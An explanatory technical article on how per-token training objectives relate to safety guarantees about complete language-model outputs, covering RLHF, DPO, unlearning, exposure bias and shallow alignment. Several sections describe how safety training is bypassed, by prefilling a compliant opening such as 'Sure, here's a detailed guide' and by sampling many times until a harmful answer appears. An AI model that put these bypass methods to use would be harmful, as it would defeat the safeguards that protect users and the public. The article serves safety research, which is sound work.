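# Per-token training objectives and guarantees about whole outputs of language models

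## What does it mean to train token by token, and what is a guarantee about a whole output?

A large language model is a computer program that calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. It writes by picking one piece, adding it to the text and calculating again. Developers mostly train these models with objectives that are a sum with one term for each piece. Safety, however, depends on the whole output. For example, usually no single word determines whether an answer contains usable instructions for a burglary. How far control over the pieces gives control over the whole is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one.

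### Tokens, texts and teacher forcing

Tokens are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, which most developers build by byte-pair encoding. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives a toy example that starts with the text "abcababc". The most frequent pair of neighbours is "ab", so the procedure adds a symbol d to replace it, and the text becomes "dcddc". The most frequent pair is then "dc", and replacing it with e gives "ede". On English text, repeating these steps expands about a hundred characters into a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, in which the most common words are single tokens.

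Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the answer. The prefix of the token $y_t$ is the part of the answer that already stands when the model predicts it, written $y_{<t}$. The probability of the complete answer is then a product of next-token probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This is the chain rule of probability. It holds for any distribution over texts and involves no approximation.

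To sample an answer, a program draws each token at random according to its probability given the tokens before it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that, by the chain rule, this produces each complete text with a probability exactly equal to the product of its token probabilities. Greedy decoding instead takes the most probable token at every step, and it can miss the most probable text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, A has two continuations with probability 0.5 each, and B has one with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a text with probability 0.3, but the most probable text starts with B and has probability 0.36.

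Greedy decoding is popular in testing because it gives the same answer every time, but that answer is one of an enormous number of possible texts. If the top token has a probability of 0.45 at each of 20 steps, a user who samples will get the greedy text about once in nine million tries.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers adjust the model's parameters so that text from a very large corpus becomes probable. The loss for one text is

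$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

a per-token loss, since it has one term for each position. The prefix in every term comes from the training text and never from the model's own output. Researchers call this teacher forcing, and *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) describes it as the implicit standard for today's models. It is also cheap. The model takes in the entire text at once, a mask hides the later tokens from each prediction, and all the positions train in parallel.

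When a language model is in use, its prefixes come from its own earlier output instead of the training text, and they may be unlike anything in the corpus. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) treat this mismatch, called exposure bias, as an imitation learning problem in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. The model is trained to copy an expert's choices in situations the expert reached, but then has to continue from situations it created itself.

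### What the later training methods score

A pretrained model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested the pretrained model Llama-2-7B on 330 harmful instructions, and it gave harmful output for 68.6% of them. The safety-trained chat version gave harmful output for none of them. When asked for detailed instructions on how to break into someone's house, it produced a 325-token refusal that began "I cannot fulfill your request." Several training methods can produce this change, and they differ in what their losses measure.

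Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on prompts paired with good answers, often ones that people wrote. For the burglary request, the pair would be the request and a refusal. Training still minimises the pretraining loss, a sum over tokens, under teacher forcing, but developers usually count only the answer's tokens and leave the prompt as context, as *WildTrace* (2026) notes.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores complete answers. In the usual recipe, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give the better one a higher number $r(x, y)$. Training then maximises

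$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

on answers that the current model itself samples, which makes the method on-policy. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over those answers, in nats. It measures how far training has moved the model from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The reward makes this a sequence-level objective: one number for the whole output. The penalty is a hybrid, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and in practice, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), developers apply it through token-level log-probabilities and do not compute the exact divergence between sequences.

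Per-token training differs most clearly from fine-tuning with a reward when the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, as in *Select and Improve* (2026). An answer that goes wrong in its last line then gets a reward of 0, the same as one that was wrong from the start. Under a per-token loss, one bad token among hundreds changes one term of the loss.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model and without sampling during training. It takes stored pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ and minimises

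$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each log-ratio is a sum over tokens. But $\sigma$ applies to the total, so the loss does not split into one term per position, and a gain at one token can offset a loss at another. DPO is thus a sequence-level objective, though one that training computes on a fixed dataset and not on the model's current output.

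Unlearning is further training whose purpose is to remove specified content. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, define the ideal result as a model that behaves as if the texts in a "forget set" had never been in its training data. The simplest method, gradient ascent, takes the ordinary loss on those texts and pushes it up instead of down. It is a likelihood penalty and a sum over tokens with the sign reversed. The method that Zhang and colleagues propose keeps only the rejected half of DPO, with the loss

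$$\frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

This loss depends on the probability of the complete text and does not split into per-token terms. So we can't infer the form of a loss from the fact that its goal is unlearning.

### One harm function, four promises

A score of the whole output is still not a guarantee about it. To state a guarantee, one needs a function that judges complete outputs. Let $h(x, y)$ be 1 if the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ is harmful, and 0 otherwise. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use such a function to define the risk of a single prompt:

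$$q(x) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[h(x, y) = 1\big].$$

In practice $h$ is another program, so a guarantee about $h$ is only as reliable as that program's judgments, and different programs can disagree widely. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) had a model answer each of 50 requests 100 times. A test that looked for stock refusal phrases found at least one successful attack for every request. Two other automatic judges found one for 80% and 50% of the requests, and manual inspection found one for about 42%. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

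A developer also cannot sensibly promise that $q(x)$ is zero. Baptista and colleagues remark that next-token prediction may give a statement such as 2 × 2 = 5 a low probability, but no hard constraint rules it out. The final step of these models gives every token a positive probability, so every harmful text of finite length has a positive probability too, unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens. Each promise therefore needs a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Below, $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, and the test case is the burglary request, with invented probabilities.

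The weakest promise is the average promise, which requires the mean risk over some collection $D$ of prompts to stay within the tolerance, $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[q(x)] \le \varepsilon$. Suppose $D$ holds a thousand prompts, 999 of them never lead to harm, and the burglary request yields working instructions half the time. The mean risk is then 0.0005, so the promise holds.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a second scoring network, a cost model, whose output is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. They first required every answer to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. They then replaced this requirement with a limit on the average cost, because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee it for all possible answers. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback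 via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give an example with two prompts in which one answer has a cost of −10 and the other a cost of 5. The average of −2.5 meets the limit, although the second answer is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation". If harm is scored only as 0 or 1, a harmless answer can't have a negative cost that offsets a harmful one, but a harmful answer still raises the average only slightly when most other answers are harmless.

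Even the average is hard to certify. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal assurance that the trained model meets the average limit the method sets. Testing does not help much when harm is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) analyzes a test in which 520 prompts produce no harmful outputs. That result is 0.77 times as probable at a true harm rate of 0.001 as at a rate of 0.0005, so it barely helps distinguish the two rates.

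The every-prompt promise removes the dilution by requiring $q(x) \le \varepsilon$ for each prompt $x$ in the collection. Our model fails it badly, with a risk of 0.5 on the burglary request. One remedy, from Peng and colleagues, is to set negative costs to zero before averaging, so that safe answers cannot offset unsafe ones. In their two-prompt example, the average becomes 2.5, so the training procedure can detect the problem. Suppose this kind of training lowers the risk on the burglary request to one in a thousand. The every-prompt promise then holds for the prompts in the collection, but it does not cover a reworded request, because that is a new prompt.

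Someone who wants the instructions can also ask again. If the samples are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is harmful is $1 - (1 - q(x))^k$, and the k-sample promise requires this to be at most $\varepsilon$ for every prompt. If the risk per answer is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts produce at least one harmful answer with probability 63%. To bring that probability down to one in a thousand, the risk per answer has to fall to about one in a million. The k-sample promise amounts to the every-prompt promise with a tolerance about $k$ times tighter.

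The gap occurs in practice. When Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests without trying to trick it, greedy decoding produced a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turn the same idea into a measurement for unlearning: the expected score of the worst answer among $k$. With a harm function of 0 and 1, this is exactly the probability of at least one harmful answer. Their estimate uses more samples than $k$. Generate $n$ answers, count the $c$ harmful ones, and compute

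$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all groups of $k$ answers that contain a harmful one. If 1 answer in 200 is harmful and $k$ is 100, the estimate is 0.5, because half of the possible groups include that answer.

The promises so far cover answers that the model writes from the beginning, while the every-prefix promise covers answers that are already partly written. Let $q(x, p)$ be the probability that the complete answer to prompt $x$ is harmful when it begins with the prefix $p$ and the model samples the rest. The promise is that $q(x, p) \le \varepsilon$ for every prompt and every prefix, however improbable, as long as the prefix still has some harmless continuation. This condition excludes a prefix that already contains the full harmful instructions, because no model could keep the promise for it. The every-prompt promise follows because the empty prefix is covered,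 and the k-sample promise also follows if the tolerance is $\varepsilon/k$.

Suppose now that the burglary request is down to a risk of one in a million, for the following reason. The model begins its answer with "Sure, here's a detailed guide" once in a million times, it then always goes on to give the instructions, and every other opening leads to a refusal. The k-sample promise holds for a thousand samples. From that one prefix, harm is certain. The two facts are compatible because

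$$q(x) = \sum_{p} \pi(p \mid x)\, q(x, p),$$

where the sum runs over all prefixes of a given length. Ordinary sampling weights each prefix by the probability that the model writes it. The every-prefix promise drops the weights.

Whether anyone needs such a strong guarantee depends on who controls the prefix. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can fix the first tokens of its answer, and some commercial interfaces have allowed this too. In tests by Qi and colleagues, such prefilling raised the share of harmful answers from near zero to over half. They also give a reason why the usual training rarely covers these prefixes. Fine-tuning covers the prefixes in its examples, and people do not naturally write answers that start explaining the burglary and then refuse. RLHF covers the prefixes the model produces. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful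 opening, so the reward rarely affects what it would write after one.

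## If token losses add up to the likelihood of a text, where can a gap arise?

It is fair to ask whether control over tokens and control over whole outputs differ at all. The loss in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning is a sum over tokens, but it is also a loss on the complete text, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = -\log \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = -\log \pi(y \mid x).$$

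Lowering the token losses on a text therefore makes the complete text more probable. This leads to the mostly correct objection that whole outputs pose no separate problem, and that developers only need to get the loss low enough.

### How far the equivalence reaches

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the target distribution, the one that the training texts come from. Since $-\log \pi = -\log p + \log(p/\pi)$, the average loss over those texts splits into two parts:

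$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \pi\big).$$

The first part, the entropy $H(p)$, is the average of $-\log p$. It depends only on the texts, so training cannot change it. Minimising the token losses therefore minimises the KL divergence between whole texts. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal. A model with zero divergence would produce every complete text, harmful or not, with the same probability as the target distribution.

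The divergence itself also splits by token. For any text, $\log(p/\pi)$ is a sum of one log-ratio per position. Take the average over texts from $p$, and for the term at position $t$ average over the next token first, with the prefix fixed. This inner average is the KL divergence between two next-token distributions. Averaging over the prefixes then gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

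The rule is exact for any two distributions over texts. Its prefixes come from the target, as in teacher forcing. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) also derives the version for the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$, in which the prefixes come from the model's own output. The KL penalty in RLHF has that form, with the reference model in place of $p$.

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, extend the argument to models whose loss has not reached its minimum. They consider small programs that read a prefix and the next $k$ tokens and output 0 or 1, as a harm classifier might. Suppose such a program outputs 1 more often on the model's continuations than on the target's, by an average margin of $\alpha$. Reweighting the model's continuations to make the flagged ones less probable then lowers the loss per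 token by at least $\alpha^2/4k$. So if a slightly larger network cannot get a noticeably lower loss, no small program can distinguish the model's text from the target's by more than a small margin. They prove this for recurrent networks, an older design than today's language models use, and the required network size does not grow with the length of the document.

This guarantee covers more than one token, but it is weaker than a guarantee of safety. The margin is an average over prefixes from the target text. The network size in the theorem grows with the inverse fourth power of the margin, so tightening the margin from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the network a hundred million times larger. The theorem also guarantees only that the model resembles its target. If the target is a web corpus, a model that matches it produces harmful text at the same rate as the corpus. For the rest of the argument,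 let $p$ be a distribution of good answers, in which harmful ones are rare or absent. Even then, a gap can arise in four ways.

### Small terms add up

A small divergence between whole texts does limit harm. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of texts, and the harmful answers are one such set. By Pinsker's inequality,

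$$\mathrm{TV}(p, \pi) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)}.$$

Suppose the model is off by an average of 0.002 nats per token, which means it typically gives the next token about 99.8% of the probability it should. Over 500 tokens the divergence adds up to 1 nat. Pinsker's inequality then allows a total variation distance of up to 0.71, which is nearly useless as a limit on the probability of harm.

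The inequality is slightly too pessimistic. Applying the same function to two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them, a standard fact that Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) set out in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*. If the target is never harmful, applying the harm function to both the target and the model shows that the model's risk is at most $1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, or 63% for 1 nat.

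*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) describes a simple chain that reaches this limit. At every step, the model picks a wrong token with probability $\epsilon$, and a single wrong token takes the text out of the target distribution permanently. With $\epsilon = 0.002$, each step adds 0.002 nats of divergence, and the model finishes 500 tokens without an error only 37% of the time. If every error led to harm, the risk would be 63%. To reduce the risk to one in a thousand, the model would need a divergence of about 0.000002 nats per token, a thousandth of its current value.

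Some of these terms may never reach zero, however long the training. The network may be too small or the training data too limited, and there are also computational obstacles. Arnon and colleagues discuss texts that consist of a large number followed by its prime factors. An ordinary program can easily produce them by choosing the primes and multiplying them. A language model that writes from left to right has to write the number first and then factor it, and there is no known efficient method for factoring large numbers.

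*VeriCache* (Yao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how small per-token differences add up in a real model. The researchers compressed the model's cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, to about a quarter of its size. This changed predictions by about 0.023 nats per token, so a typical token kept 98% of its probability. Over 250 tokens, the change added up to about 6 nats, which left a typical text from the original model with only about 1/400 of its original probability. On a coding task with the same compression, a word-overlap score stayed above 75% of its normal level, but the share of outputs in a valid format fell almost to zero. The experiment was not about safety, but it shows how a score that gives credit for each token can miss a failure of the whole output.

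A large total is not always a bad sign. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a graph reasoning task and found that the divergence between whole sequences grew in proportion to their length. Yet at every length tested, the models gave a reasonable probability to most good answers, and picking the best of several samples still worked. Theorems in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) and *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) show precisely how whether errors must grow with length also depends on the measure of distance and on whether the model can represent its target.

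### Averages do not bound rare events

The training loss is an average over prompts as well as texts, so harm on rare prompts barely changes it, just as it barely affects a guarantee about the average. Suppose for one prompt in a million the target always refuses, while the model refuses only one time in a thousand and otherwise gives harmful instructions. The divergence for that prompt is $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats, but it adds only 0.0000069 nats to the average. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives this averaging as the reason models remain prone to very bad outputs on a few rare inputs.

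Rare outputs to a common prompt are just as hard to see. If a model matches a harmless target except that one answer in a million is harmful, the divergence is about a millionth of a nat, or two billionths of a nat per token for a 500-token answer. Angell and colleagues point out that with a million such queries a day, a model with this level of risk gives an average of one harmful answer a day.

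In principle a developer could rule this out by showing that the divergence for each prompt is below a millionth of a nat, but in practice nobody can measure it. The observed loss is the divergence plus the entropy of the target, and the entropy is unknown because nobody has the exact probabilities of the target texts. A loss of 600 nats per answer might be 600 nats of entropy and no divergence, or 599 nats of entropy and 1 nat of divergence. Chen and colleagues make the same point about pretraining data, and mention one exception, in which the target is itself a model whose probabilities one can look up.

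### Some prefixes hardly count

If we write out the average in the chain rule, each prefix $s$ contributes

$$p(s \mid x)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, s)\big).$$

When the target never produces $s$, the weight is zero, so the model's behaviour after $s$ does not affect the loss, even with more data of the same kind.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Position* with an artificial language whose texts are a run of a's followed by equally many b's. The prefix "abaa" has no valid continuation, because an a cannot follow a b. A model can still add letters to make the numbers of a's and b's equal, and a normally trained model did so for 43.7% of such prefixes. The researchers then trained two more models with an extra loss term, using helpful data for one and poisoned data for the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but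 their success rates on the invalid prefixes differed widely.

The 43.7% rate is also a point in favour of ordinary training. The rate was zero before training, so the model had learned some of the rule and applied it where no training data required it to. A safety-trained model may likewise refuse after prefixes that were not in its training data, but we cannot tell from the loss whether it does.

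The problem can arise even when the weight isn't exactly zero. Reizinger and colleagues also consider a certain family of models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. They prove that for any positive divergence, however small, another distribution within that divergence of the model gets the task wrong on a sufficiently long prompt. Such long prompts are so improbable under the training distribution that errors on them add almost nothing to the divergence.

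Training a model on its own output can improve its accuracy, but it helps only with prefixes that the model often writes. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to imitate larger ones on mathematics. Average accuracy was 1.8 percentage points higher when the prefixes came from the small model's own answers than when they came from the larger models' answers. The advantage was 3.55 points when training used up to 4,096 tokens per answer.

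### What happens when training blocks only the opening

The earlier burglary request shows how rare events and neglected prefixes combine. Suppose that before safety training, the model opens its answer with "Sure, here's a detailed guide" with probability 0.6. After this opening it gives working instructions with probability 0.9, and after any other opening it refuses. The risk of working instructions is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Safety training then cuts the probability of this opening to 0.001 but leaves the probability of working instructions after it at 0.9.

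| Situation | Calculation | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, before training | 0.6 × 0.9 | 54% |
| One answer, after training | 0.001 × 0.9 | 0.09% |
| At least one of 1,000 answers, after training | 1 − (1 − 0.0009)¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 59% |
| One answer, after training, opening supplied | 0.9 | 90% |

With a tolerance of one in a thousand, the model meets the every-prompt promise on this request. It fails the k-sample promise with k = 1,000, and it exceeds the tolerance of the every-prefix promise by a factor of 900.

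The chain rule holds throughout. Suppose the target opens harmfully once in a thousand times but then always refuses, and count the opening and the continuation as one step each. Before training, the opening contributes 0.908 nats to the divergence. The continuation contributes only 0.001 × log 10, or 0.0023 nats, because the model refuses after a harmful opening with probability 0.1, while the target always does. Training that fixes only the opening removes 99.7% of the divergence. The model would still fail to refuse 90% of the time after a harmful opening, but correcting this would lower the loss by only 0.0023 nats.

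Ordinary refusal examples don't contain the harmful opening, so they give the continuation a weight of zero, while on-policy training gives it a weight of 0.001. Real models seem to follow this pattern. Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their pretrained versions on harmful answers and found that they diverged by far the most at the first few tokens.

### A penalty comes without a target

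So far there has always been a target distribution $p$ for the model to match. The RLHF objective has one too, although the developer never writes it down. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, give the standard result that, over all possible distributions, the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty is

$$q^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

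Maximising the objective amounts to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q^{*})$, so the chain rule applies again, with prefixes generated by the model. A real model may be unable to reproduce $q^{*}$, but what it should do is still well defined.

A likelihood penalty on its own has no such solution. Suppose the reference model responds to the burglary request with a particular set of instructions (probability 0.6), a paraphrase of them (0.1) or a refusal (0.3). A developer penalises the first response by minimising its $\log \pi(y \mid x)$. This loss falls without limit as the response's probability goes to zero, and it is the same whether the lost probability goes to the refusal or to the paraphrase. Where it goes depends on how the network computes the probabilities.

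If $\beta = 1$ and the reward is −5 for both versions of the instructions and 0 for the refusal, harmful answers have a probability of about 1.5% in $q^{*}$. If the reward model mistakenly gives the paraphrase 0 as well, that probability rises to about 26%. The developer can calculate this second target in advance and see that it is bad.

The four gaps lead to different failures. In exposure bias, small errors add up and can carry a long answer away from anything in the training text. Repeated sampling reveals rare events that an average conceals, and it can also bring back supposedly unlearned content. Shallow alignment arises when training neglects some prefixes, so prefilling works and a model that has begun a harmful answer tends to finish it. A likelihood penalty without a target can shift probability to texts that nobody meant to encourage.

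## Do small errors grow as a model continues its own text?

Errors can accumulate over a text even if the error rate stays constant. If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong regardless of the prefix, a text of 2,000 tokens will on average contain twice as many errors as a text of 1,000. The usual claim about exposure bias is that after one odd token, the next is more likely to be odd too. If that is right, doubling the length more than doubles the expected number of errors, and a low loss on training text is weak evidence about the quality of long answers.

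Bengio and colleagues raised the problem for neural text generators in 2015, and Ranzato and colleagues defined exposure bias in 2016. He, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019) that most researchers had come to believe the claim and had proposed more than a dozen alternatives to teacher forcing, but that hardly anyone had measured how serious the problem was.

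### A bound that grows with the square of the length

The mathematics of how such errors grow comes from imitation learning. A program that learns to drive from an expert's recordings sees only a car near the middle of its lane. If it steers slightly wrong, it drifts toward the edge of the road, where it has no recordings to copy, and steers worse. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on the total error that grows with the square of the number of steps.

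The derivation is short. Suppose that every prefix has one right next token, and that on prefixes from the target the model picks a wrong token at position $t$ with probability $\epsilon_t$, which averages $\epsilon$ over the $T$ positions. Until its first error, the model's text is identical to the target's, so the first error falls at position $t$ with probability at most $\epsilon_t$. In the worst case every later token is wrong too, which makes $T-t+1$ errors. The expected number of errors is therefore at most

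$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon.$$

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which the errors really do grow this way, with an expected number of

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac12.$$

A simple copying task gives the same formula. Each text is all 0s or all 1s, and the prompt supplies the first digit. The model copies the previous digit but flips it with probability 0.001. On training prefixes, it averages 0.1 errors over 100 tokens. On its own text, it keeps copying a flipped digit until the next flip, so it averages 4.7 errors. Over 200 tokens, the averages are 0.2 on training prefixes and 17.7 on its own text, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors on its own text.

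The bound counts errors, but a harm function applies to the complete answer, so a harmful answer counts once however many errors it contains. The same argument then gives a bound on risk that grows more slowly with length. The model's text differs from the target's somewhere with probability at most $T\epsilon$, so its risk exceeds the target's by at most $T\epsilon$. If the first error already makes an answer harmful, it doesn't matter whether more errors follow. Exposure bias matters for safety when the first error is harmless but makes a harmful continuation more likely.

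Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to expose the program to its own mistakes during training. The best-known version is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced. The program first trains on the expert's recordings. It then acts on its own, and the expert labels every situation it reached with the right action. The program trains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

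Its guarantee replaces $T^2\epsilon$ with $uT\epsilon$, plus a constant, where $\epsilon$ is an error rate on situations the program itself reached and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The bound comes from considering a text that the model begins and the expert finishes. Moving the handover one token later changes the total cost only if the model's token there is wrong, and then by at most $u$. Moving it from the start of the text to the end takes $T$ such steps.

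For harm, $u$ measures whether a safe writer could still prevent a harmful answer. After "Sure, here's a detailed guide", a safe writer can still decline, so the opening alone adds almost no harm. But some later token completes the instructions, and at that token the increase in harm is 1. The guarantee uses the largest increase over all prefixes the model might reach, so for harm it is formally no better than $T\epsilon$. The derivation is more informative than the bound, because it shows that errors add little harm while the answer can still be made safe, if the writer knows how to recover.

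DAgger needs an expert who can continue any prefix, however strange, and a training corpus can't do that. In on-policy distillation, a stronger model acts as the expert for a weaker one. Bengio and colleagues had proposed a substitute that needs no expert, scheduled sampling, which randomly replaces some tokens in the training prefix with the model's own predictions. The token to predict still comes from the original text. If the text is "She plays the violin" and the model's own second token is "the", the prefix becomes "She the" and the model is trained to predict another "the". Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, repeats an earlier objection that this violates the learning framework behind the method. DAgger's expert would instead supply a token that fits the altered prefix.

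### When the model can represent its target

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per token as given. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) examines how well a model performs after training on a given number of texts with the log loss, the usual per-token loss. The result is much more favourable to teacher forcing than the older theory, if some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the target exactly.

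They measure distance with the squared Hellinger distance,

$$D_H^2(p,\pi) = \sum_{z}\Big(\sqrt{p(z)}-\sqrt{\pi(z)}\Big)^2,$$

where $z$ runs over all prompts with their complete answers. Let $\Pi$ be the set of models that training can choose from, and let $n$ be the number of training texts. If $\Pi$ contains the target, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the model $\hat\pi$ with the lowest log loss satisfies

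$$D_H^2(p,\hat\pi) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The length $T$ does not appear in the bound. The bound also limits the model's average risk of harm. If the target is never harmful, $p(z)$ is zero for every harmful $z$, so the harmful terms in the sum add up to the model's average risk, which is therefore at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. If the target has an average risk of $r$, the model's is at most $2r + 2D_H^2$.

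With $2^{1000}$ candidate models and $\delta$ at 1%, about 1.4 million training texts bring the average risk below one in a thousand, whether the answers have 50 tokens or 50,000. The formula does not give a useful guarantee for existing language models. If we count every setting of 7 billion 16-bit parameters as a separate candidate, the same calculation gives about 155 trillion texts. This way of counting is crude, and trained networks generally do far better than it suggests.

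The proof that the error doesn't compound is clearest when the target has one right token at each step. Foster and colleagues look at the probability that the model and the target disagree anywhere in a text. That probability is the same whether the prefixes come from the model or from the target, because the prefixes are identical up to the first disagreement. The older argument starts from an average error rate per token, which does not show whether the errors cluster in a few texts or are spread over many, one in each. Training on the log loss limits the share of texts that contain any error.

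A second condition is that the model uses the same parameters at every position, as language models do. With separate parameters for each position, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with the length, and the dependence on length returns. When parameters are shared and the target is in $\Pi$, Foster and colleagues prove that no method, even one that queries an expert, such as DAgger, improves the dependence on length for every set of models. Querying can still help in other ways. They construct a two-step task in which the expert's first step is very hard to imitate, but mistakes are easy to correct at the second. A learner that only has recordings of the expert must learn the hard step, while DAgger can skip it and learn the correction.

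Their experiments partly support the theory. They trained networks to imitate expert networks of the same design, so that a perfect imitation existed. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, performance relative to the expert did not get worse as episodes grew from 50 to 500 steps. It did get worse in their language task, where a small transformer had to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. They attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex network. The explanation is plausible, but they measured the expert's complexity only with a rough proxy, which did rise with length. Under this explanation, length can still affect the result through $|\Pi|$, even though it no longer appears explicitly in the formula.

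Like any bound on the average, the guarantee allows a high risk on a rare prompt and offers no protection against prefilling.

### When no available model matches the target

No network reproduces the distribution of human text exactly, so models are always somewhat misspecified in practice. Even with unlimited data, training can therefore only select among imperfect models, and minimizing the log loss can lead to a poor choice.

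Suppose the target never answers harmfully and training chooses between two models. Model A matches the target on 999 prompts in a thousand. On the remaining prompt, it gives every token of the right answer half the probability it should have. Model B answers every prompt harmfully 40% of the time and otherwise matches the target. B's excess loss is $-\log 0.6$, or 0.51 nats per answer, at any length. A's is $0.001 \times T \times \log 2$ for answers of $T$ tokens, which is 0.07 nats at 100 tokens and 0.69 nats at 1,000. Training therefore selects A when the answers are short and B when they are long, even though at both lengths A answers harmfully at most 0.1% of the time on average and B does so 40% of the time.

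Rohatgi and colleagues study how bad such choices can get. They compare the trained model with the best one available:

$$D_H^2(p,\hat\pi) \le C \cdot \min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H^2(p,\pi) + \text{an error that vanishes as } n \text{ grows}.$$

An approximation factor $C$ of 1 would mean that training finds the best available model. For the log loss, they show that $C$ can grow in proportion to length, and can be infinite if a model can assign a token zero probability. Modifications such as mixing in the target's own token probabilities, where these are known, keep $C$ roughly proportional to length but do not reduce it further.

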